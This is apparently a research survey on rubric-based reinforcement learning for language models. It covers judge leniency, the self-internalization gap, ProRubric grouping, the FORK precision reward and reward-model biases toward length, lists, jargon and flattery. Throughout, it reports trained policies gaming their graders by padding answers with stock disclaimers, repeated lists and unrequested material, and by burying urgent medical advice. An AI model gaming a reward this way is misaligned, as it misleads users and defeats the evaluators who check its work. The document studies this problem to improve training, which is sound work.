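Fan and Yoon tested how much a verdict depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had credited when intact, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. In a control version, GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements and kept the required content, and the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content lowered the rate by only 11 points more than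 removing generic statements did. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some answers, but that seems unlikely to explain why the judges still gave credit so often.

One undeserved rubric credit can turn a penalty into a reward. Suppose four answers score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, for a mean of 0.55. GRPO reinforces the last answer because it scored above the mean. If the grader gave that answer a credit it didn't deserve and its true score is 0.5, the mean should have been 0.525, and GRPO should have made the answer less likely.

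### A check that uses only the policy

Running a panel of three large models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy first writes answers with the rubric included in its prompt. The software then computes how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt, and how probable it finds them when it has only the user's question. The gap is the difference between the two average log-probabilities per token:

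$$\Delta=\ell^{\text{question only}}-\ell^{\text{with rubric}}$$

Suppose the policy gives each token of such an answer a probability of 0.8 with the rubric and 0.6 without it. The gap is $\ln 0.6-\ln 0.8\approx-0.29$. If training raises the second probability to 0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.13. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it.

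This works because answers score much higher when the model can see the rubric while writing them. The panel gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, and training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria, and mainly had to learn which ones people would apply to a given question.

Under the weak medical judge, the gap shrank until about the point where the panel's score peaked, then widened. The two turning points fell on the same checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies and were 75 steps apart for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Stopping training when the gap was smallest would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points if training had stopped at the training judge's highest score.

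Answers grew most under the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science, and the gap stopped shrinking in those runs. These results count against the idea that longer answers shrink the gap by adding predictable boilerplate.

However, the gap can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy the rubric. In both runs with the strong judge, the gap, the training judge's score and the panel's score were all at their best near the last checkpoint, which suggested that training had gone well.

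### Judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the starting model with the final checkpoint of the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel of three judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, the panel preferred the trained model when it had the rubric and the starting model when it didn't.

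The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Starting model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges agreed on the direction of the changes in completeness, factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. The starting model also won the rubric-free comparison in the other three runs. The closest was the science run with the strong judge, where the trained model won 37.6% of the time. In both fields the overall rating fell much further with the weak judge, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, so using the strong judge did help.

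The decline was smaller on HealthBench prompts. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points and factual correctness by 0.42, even as the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21 to 31. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, so the problem isn't limited to criteria written by a language model.

A second research group reproduced the result in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), using the same starting model, rubric source and instructions for the rubric-free judge, but a newer training judge. The trained policy won only 3.1% of comparisons with the starting model in medicine and 38.6% in science. The medical answers grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195, which must be close to the 2,000-token limit.

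These win rates reflect one reasonable view of what makes a good medical answer. The judge is instructed to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. When Ryu and colleagues tried different instructions on several policies trained with modified rewards, one policy's win rate went from 20.7% to 88.6%, and another's from 14.3% to 65.2%. They left the ordinary rubric-trained policy out of this comparison, so we don't know how its win rate would have changed. The separate ratings are easier to interpret than the overall winner, because readers can decide how much accuracy they would give up, and how much more they would read, for a more complete answer.

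### Where the extra points came from

Mahmoud and colleagues think the problem arises because it is much easier to list the facts, warnings and layout features a good answer should contain than to anticipate every way an answer could mislead or wander. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, while 1.1% was unclassified. On HealthBench, the presence-based and absence-based shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

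The table shows what the criteria asked for and how often answers met them before and after training with the strong judge:

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21% | 34% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28% | 46% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35% | 58% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 26% | 60% |
| Follows a style or layout | 11.3% | 54% | 60% |
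| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36% | 39% |
| Avoids something forbidden | 5.0% | 59% | 53% |

Safety disclaimers improved the most. A typical criterion requires the answer to recommend consulting a healthcare provider, and one stock sentence can satisfy it on almost any medical prompt. When each improvement is multiplied by its weight, disclaimers account for about 2.9 of the 13.5 points the policy gained. That is more than a fifth of the gain, although disclaimers carried only a twelfth of the weight. Some of the added warnings were surely useful, since physicians ask for them too. But the rubric-free judges rated the trained model's answers slightly lower on safety despite the added disclaimers.

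Lists can earn credit in a similar way. If a criterion requires at least three symptoms, a policy that lists eight has a good chance of including the right ones, and it loses nothing for the other five unless a criterion forbids them. Lists accounted for another 3.2 points of the gain, and specific facts for 6.2. Formatting was a minor source of reward in this run. Style criteria, such as clear language without jargon, contributed only about 0.6 points because the starting model already met more than half of them.

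As the medical answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, they made more factual claims and more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from different checkpoints, because hard questions have both low rubric scores and many errors, which would hide the effect of training if all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (−0.01).

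This suggests that the answers became less reliable mainly because they said more. A model that gets one claim in ten wrong makes two errors in an answer with 20 claims and five in an answer with 50. The rubric-free judges rate factual correctness by the number of errors and give the lowest rating for five or more, so the rating can fall even if the error rate doesn't change. The number of errors matters because a patient who acts on one can be harmed even if the other claims are true.

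Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations can't show that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, but independent evidence confirms that medical rubrics overlook serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model that hadn't seen the rubric insert a single clinical error into an answer and leave the rest unchanged. Doctors and other clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Both versions often received the same score under the rubrics of HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. In one case, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose.

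The rubrics were better at catching errors about facts they specifically mentioned. In a separate test with known correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that check particular facts, and the share of hard cases in which the true and false answers tied rose from 3.6% to 39%. Presence-based criteria therefore give some protection against error, since an answer that states the wrong dose fails a criterion that requires the right one, but they give little protection against false statements about anything the rubric's writer left out.

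### Adding penalties and measuring precision

When Ryu and colleagues gave absence-based criteria more weight in medicine, the trained policy's win rate against the starting model rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and answers still averaged 9,106 characters. This suggests that too much weight on presence-based criteria was not the whole problem. They also added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct, which brought the win rate to 4.3%.

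A plausible reason is that these two criteria apply to the whole answer. An answer with two unnecessary sentences fails the necessity criterion, and so does one with forty. When every sampled answer is long and contains some padding, they all fail, and the criterion has no effect on GRPO's comparison of them.

The approach that worked was to judge each sentence. Ryu and colleagues call an answer's rubric score its *recall*, because it measures how much of the wanted content is there. They added a measure of *precision*, the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. To decide what is necessary, a judge matches sentences to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which its sentences share equally, so if four sentences repeat the same advice, each gets a quarter. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. The reward, named FORK,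 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights this is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.25 scores 0.38. A more selective answer with a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.6 scores 0.65, although it covers less of the rubric.

With this reward, the medical policy won 68.0% of comparisons with the starting model, and its answers averaged 3,533 characters. Recall was 32.5%, compared with 35.7% after ordinary rubric training and 22.6% for the starting model. The rubric-free judge rated these answers as more complete than the ones 2.6 times as long. Some of this success was expected, because the reward favors the same qualities that the judge's instructions emphasize.

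In one sample, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The policy trained with the ordinary reward, which measures only coverage, gives a reasonable reply, wishes the user well and signs off as "Qwen". It then adds a list of emergency symptoms, signs off again and starts over with "Detailed Information". The text breaks off mid-sentence after recommending the same three antihistamines four times. Repeating them meets no new criterion, but a coverage reward doesn't penalize it, and each restart is another chance to mention something the rubric asks for.

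A sample from the science run contains a different kind of padding. The policy correctly calculates the work done by a force around a closed curve as $2\pi$. It then adds a verification step in which it wrongly calls the force conservative, which would make the work zero, explains away the contradiction, and repeats its original answer. Ryu and colleagues report that the policy trained with FORK did neither of these on the same two prompts.

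Their results fit the view that rubrics fail to penalize unnecessary and false content, but there are other possible explanations. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets minor items make up for a missing major one. FORK changes both what the reward measures and how it is combined, so either change could explain its results. Shan and Shao describe exploitation as overfitting to a single fixed rubric, in which case varying the rubric during training might help.

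The precision measure also depends on a fallible judge. The training judge's verdicts on whether a sentence is necessary correlated at only 0.53 with those of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for verdicts on whether it is correct. Frontier models aren't fully reliable either. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 credited a coding criterion after finding a few examples that met it and overlooking others that didn't. GPT-5.4 was a member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel and the reference judge for FORK.

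Counting sentences could also lead a policy to pack more into each one, because a sentence that helps to meet several criteria gets credit for each of them. The FORK answer to the question about coughing ends its list of steps with one sentence of more than 60 words that recommends a physical examination, allergy testing, three kinds of medicine, a humidifier, drinking enough fluids and avoiding cigarette smoke.

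## Clinical answers that bury the key decision

A user types, "My baby has a fever," and a small model trained on medical rubrics replies with 10,890 characters, or roughly 1,800 words. The answer fails both of the physician-written criteria that apply to this conversation. The first requires a referral that conveys enough urgency without being alarmist, and that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from getting care. The second requires the model either to find out the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation.

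The example comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which attributes the decline mostly to adding up the points. Its main experiments test this by keeping the wording of the criteria fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to the lack of penalties in the rubrics.

### Coverage and appropriateness

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on RubricHub's medical prompts. The training judge was Doubao-mini. They ran each main setting with three random seeds and took two measurements, both from HealthBench.

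*Rubric coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each individual conversation. The policy trains on the same kind of checklist, and published work usually reports this score. *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which practicing physicians wrote and which are never used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from a different company than the training judge, scored both.

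Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, a decline that a developer tracking only coverage would have missed. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's runs and saved more checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, so much of the decline came early.

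The direction of the change is more certain than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 score), though it does worse on complex answers. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, gave much lower scores, which fell from 33.7 to 14.4. Scores from Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, fell only from 78.0 to 69.8.

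Before training, the judge Doubao-lite passed 27.5% of the physician criteria that another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked as unmet. After training, it passed about 45%. One likely reason is that the key advice was often still in the answers but hard to find. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. A judge that searches for the instruction will give credit for it, but one that checks whether a worried reader would notice it may not.

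### Why a sum pays for easy items

Under a weighted sum, each criterion an answer meets adds a fixed amount to the score, its share of the total weight, regardless of how hard it is to meet or what else the answer contains. Suppose a correct triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care) and a reminder to drink fluids have equal weights. Both add the same amount, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while almost any model can write the reminder. The policy can therefore raise its score fastest by adding easy items such as reminders.

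This argument concerns the incentive and doesn't prove that GRPO will follow it. But the incentive itself can be measured before any training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale:

- Naming a concrete item from the checklist, without analyzing it, added 7.3 points.
- Naming only the general topic changed the reward by −0.4.
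- Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by +0.3.
- Deleting the answer's key recommendation cost 0.9.

A paraphrase that kept the meaning added 1.1 points, so the drop from deleting the key advice is too small to distinguish from the judge's noise. The drop is small partly because these rubrics have around 30 criteria, so missing an average one lowers the score by only about three points. A generous judge may also infer the missing advice from the rest of the answer. If the effects of the edits add up, an answer that drops its main recommendation and mentions one extra item gains more than six points.

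The reward was also higher for answers that added relevant, substantive material nobody had requested. Such additions earned 22.7 points, about three times as much as naming an item, but they take more text and knowledge.

### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers then retrained the 4-billion-parameter model under different conditions:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean characters |
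|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, drift penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, drift penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
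| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this doesn't show that length is harmless. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison at nearly equal length, in which a variant of ProRubric, the paper's own method, averaged 11,500 characters per answer and scored 36.3 on appropriateness, ten points above the ordinary sum.

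GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did (rank correlation 0.84), so a quirk of the evaluating judge can't explain the result. But every rubric-trained policy in these comparisons was trained with Doubao-mini as the judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors in the training judge. A stronger training judge limited the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs and might have done so here too.

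A penalty on drift from the starting model reduced coverage and barely helped appropriateness at a strength of 0.01. At 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but mostly because the penalty prevented the policy from learning, and coverage was less than two points above the untrained model's.

**The data.** RubricHub also supplies example answers, each the best of six samples by rubric score. Supervised fine-tuning on these raised appropriateness to 66.3, higher than any policy in the table, and coverage to about 35, level with the best policy. Selecting answers by rubric score evidently doesn't ruin them by itself. This control is looser than the others because the fine-tuning set mixed four fields and gave the model finished answers to imitate. The fine-tuned model also lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, compared with 2.6 for the policy trained on the sum.

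Tripling the weight of critical criteria, ignoring duplicates and formatting, and penalizing needless tests made no difference. A policy can still make up for a missing critical item with easy ones, though it needs more of them under these weights.

**How verdicts were combined.** The researchers grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it was met. Appropriateness rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Replacing the sum with a single overall rating, the other method Gunjal and colleagues had tried, recovered nearly 40%. Coverage was higher than under the sum in both cases, so the improvement didn't come from learning less. These two runs are the best evidence that summing causes part of the harm.

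The *KMed-31B Technical Report*, from the South Korean company NAVER, describes a similar contrast with another base model. Training on a sum for 200 steps gave a raw score of 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 50.5 for a single overall rating. Adjusting for length reversed the order, with 3.8 for the sum and 31.9 for the overall rating. Answers trained on the sum were about twice as long and met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, against 72.9%. The team suggests that an overall rating stops rising once further items no longer change the judge's impression, whereas a sum keeps rising with each additional item met. The adjusted score penalizes length by design, so it can't show whether the medical advice itself got worse.

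### Groups that must hold together

ProRubric, short for Protocol-level Rubrics, sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. For each criterion, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it doesn't. A group $I_k$ carries the combined weight $\tilde w_k$ of its criteria, and the reward is

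$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

The product is 1 only if every $q_i$ in the group is 1, so a single failure removes the group's whole credit.

Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has six criteria of equal weight. Three concern urgency: asking the baby's age, listing the danger signs, and saying clearly when to go to the emergency room. Three concern home care: fluids, light clothing, and a safe dose of fever medicine. A short answer meets all the urgency criteria and none of the home care ones, while a long answer meets every criterion except the emergency instruction and the dose.

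| Answer | Sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Short, all of urgency | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long, two items from each group | 0.67 | 0 |
| Long, with the dose added | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The long answer scores higher under the sum, but the short one scores higher under grouping. If the long answer adds the dose, the two tie under grouping, even though the long answer still doesn't say when to go to the emergency room. They tie because the reward still adds up the groups, so a complete home-care section can make up for a failed urgency section.

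Grouping also changes how much an easy item is worth. If the policy meets each criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others, the expected gain from making criterion $i$ certain, when it would otherwise be missing, is

$$\frac{\tilde w_k}{\sum_\ell \tilde w_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\;j\ne i}p_j$$

In the fever example, a reminder about fluids is always worth 1/6, or about 0.17, under the sum. Under grouping, it is worth $0.5\times0.3\times0.3=0.045$ if the policy meets each of the other home-care criteria 30% of the time, and 0.405 if it meets them 90% of the time. Grouping therefore rewards the policy most for finishing a section that is almost complete.

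Grouping can't penalize faults that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric adds a *failure clause* to each group, a condition that voids the group's credit. One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups. The group on recognizing an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as not urgent, and the group on possible causes fails if the answer gives only benign explanations. The group on communication fails if the answer ends without a summary of the main safety message. This last clause may help a frightened reader, but it could also teach the policy to end its answers with a recap.

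In practice, a language model rewrites each group once, before training, as a paragraph that includes the failure clause. The training judge then gives the paragraph one verdict, so there are no separate verdicts for software to multiply.

When the edits were repeated under the new reward, naming an item added 2.2 points, down from 7.3, and adding a needless test lowered the score by 5.8. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2. This is probably because many of the untrained model's answers already earned no credit for the relevant group, so the deletion couldn't reduce it further.

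Other researchers had already questioned the plain sum. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about images and set the whole reward to zero if an answer failed any essential criterion. Their main comparison also changed other parts of the grading, so it doesn't isolate the effect of this rule.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) mapped which criteria depend on others. On 500 HealthBench prompts, a plain sum of the criteria scored 56.7. A strict rule that cancels a criterion's credit when its prerequisite fails scored 54.6, and a softer rule that usually leaves some of the credit scored 62.9. Lv and colleagues see strict rules as brittle because a judge's mistake about one criterion also cancels the credit for others. But they measured only rubric scores, which can rise even as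 answers become less appropriate.

### The gap that remains

ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. On the fever prompt, its policy wrote a 5,277-character response that met both physician criteria. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ProRubric raised appropriateness from 29.5 to 45.8. Both models still scored about 17 points below their untrained versions. Removing the failure clauses lowered the smaller model's score by 2.3 points, about the size of the variation between seeds, so most of the gain seems to come from the grouping.

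The researchers give two reasons for the remaining gap. They describe the untrained model's answers as conservative, which keeps appropriateness high but leaves most of the coverage criteria unmet. ProRubric also still sums across its groups, so extra material still raises the score. In their view, the method does less damage because more of what it adds is substantive, but it doesn't remove the incentive to add material.

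Another of their experiments suggests that adding up the groups isn't the main reason. When they merged all the criteria into a single group, leaving nothing to add up, appropriateness was 36.9, the same as with several groups. This setup provided less training signal, because in about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward. Even so, the policy's answers averaged 9,600 characters.

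A missing criterion seems to matter about as much as the summing. The researchers added one general item to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With an ordinary sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. With ProRubric, it raised the score to 43.1, and coverage didn't fall in either case. The researchers left this item out of ProRubric because it nearly duplicates the physician criteria used in the test. Even so, the result is evidence that the two explanations are compatible, since fixing both the sum and the omission helped more than fixing either one.

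Combining methods can also reduce the loss of appropriateness. ProRubric with a drift penalty of 0.01 scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, with answers of about 4,900 characters. This recovers most of the lost appropriateness but gives up roughly half of the coverage gain.

### Other kinds of writing

The researchers trained separate policies for science, dialogue and creative or professional writing. The physician criteria don't apply there, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored every field on four general ones: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids needless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. In a separate test, two judges compared whole answers without a rubric. The table gives the effects of training on a weighted sum, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts from the comparisons:

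| Field | Change in appropriateness | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, training on the sum improved results on every measure. The writing reward also gave 18.9 points for adding unrequested material, so an incentive to add more doesn't always make answers worse. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but they don't settle the question.

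The science result depends on how much a judge values completeness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, but when it scored needless material separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred. The untrained model's pass rate was 35% to 42%. The trained answers were more complete but more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred them despite the repetition, while GPT-5.6-luna usually didn't. People may disagree in the same way. A researcher surveying a field may want every method listed. ResearchQA rewards that kind of breadth, and ProRubric scored slightly below the plain sum on it.

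Summing is also a weaker explanation in science. Naming an item there left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, because the criteria require things like a derivation, not just a mention. Grouping the original criteria or giving one overall rating recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria and include penalties, while those in the other fields average 27 to 32 criteria, all positive. With only four fields to compare, the researchers can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of these differences in form.

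## Headings, lists and template answers

The habits described so far mostly add content, such as disclaimers, extra list items and unrequested advice. A grader can also reward layout and wording when the content stays the same. Most measurements of this effect come from reward models and from LLM judges that compare whole answers, rather than from judges that check a rubric.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

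A correlation between format and score is weak evidence that graders reward format, because good answers may have more headings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. GPT-4o answers a question and rewrites its answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by turning prose into a list. Since any rewriting may change other things, GPT-4o then rewrites that version to remove the feature. The graders compare the two rewritten versions and never see the original.

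The five features were length, structure (lists), jargon, vagueness and flattery. A vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The graders were three LLM judges and four reward models, all trained on the open preference dataset Skywork v0.2. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the three were the researchers, because the questions were about language-processing research.

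The reward models chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vague answer about 61% of the time. They chose the list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time, but the LLM judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

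On average, the reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of individual pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only 12.6% for structure. Some of this mismatch is noise, since people often disagreed with one another, especially about length. But random votes would pull people's choices toward 50%, so noise can't explain why people rejected wordy and jargon-filled answers so much more often than the reward models did.

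The bias probably comes partly from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, although people mostly disliked jargon in the rewritten pairs. In ordinary data, technical terms may often appear in more expert answers, and a reward model can't easily separate the effect of the terms from that of the expertise. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on the same collection but gave some pairs more weight than others. Its accuracy rose by 14.2 points on test cases where the wrong answer has the more appealing style, and its overall accuracy held steady.

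Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the model to keep preferring the other one. This took 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
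|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |

The reward models' disagreement with people fell by clearly more than sampling error only for vagueness and jargon. For structure, the models' preference for lists already matched people's, so training them against lists increased the disagreement. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

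These tests only examine the reward model, and a policy trained with a corrected one might learn a different shortcut. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither change occurred without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none included the evidence needed to show that a bias was gone and hadn't been replaced by another. That would require measuring several features in the answers of a policy trained on the corrected reward.

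### Formatting in judges and in rankings

*Judging the Judges* compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred Markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Most of these judges had a much stronger bias toward formatting than toward length.

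Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred Markdown only 57% of the time, while every AI judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The human result seems to conflict with the earlier study, where people chose the list in nearly nine out of ten pairs. One possible reason is that GPT-4o, when told to make an answer more structured, improved its organization as well as its layout. The human sample here is also very small.

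The preference for formatting varies with the question. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) studied a newer Skywork reward model, which led a major ranking of reward models at the time. The paper used three language models to add or remove one formatting feature at a time. Across a broad mix of 512 prompts, bold type raised the reward by 0.39, lists made almost no difference (+0.02), and emojis lowered it by 2.20. On prompts asking for how-to guides, lists raised it by 2.30. A policy trained mostly on how-to questions could therefore learn a habit of using lists that it wouldn't learn from the same reward model on a broad mix of prompts.

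Their main method searches for biases nobody has thought of. A language model proposes features that might raise the reward, and software keeps those that the reward model favors but an LLM judge disfavors. On political questions, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. When users asked about events that never happened, it gave higher scores to answers with invented details, which the judge chose only 15.6% of the time. A bias in the reward model doesn't guarantee a habit in the policy, since a policy might never write triple spaces often enough for training to reinforce them.

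Reward models can also favor confident wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that the accuracy of five reward models dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. They reduced this bias by finding and removing the direction in the model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones. The same technique didn't work well on another bias, for or against text that resembles the writing of particular language models.

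Formatting also affects rankings based on human votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the regression that ranks models: length and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. The regression estimates the probability that model A beats model B as

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\operatorname{logistic}\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\right)$$

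$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z_k$ is the difference between the answers in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is how much that feature sways voters. For length, the difference is divided by the sum of the two lengths, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The ranking uses only the strengths.

With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had a much larger effect than the three formatting features. Like the length correction for AlpacaEval, this regression may take away credit that a model deserves. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes similar controls in another ranking.

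### Templates under rubric training

A judge that checks one criterion at a time has less room to reward an attractive layout, but the rubric itself may require one. Yang and colleagues print two of RubricHub's rubrics in full. The first is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its 16 criteria include a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Another criterion requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. The second rubric is for a question about the chance that a die shows a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The answer is one half, but the rubric requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. A policy trained on these rubrics would learn to write headings even if the judge had no bias toward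 formatting.

Generic criteria such as "well-organized" make this worse, because one layout can satisfy them on every prompt.

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter policy, the training judge's score kept rising after step 240, while the score from the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell. The gap between them widened from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, which Yang and colleagues tested on ResearchQA, the reference score fell more, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

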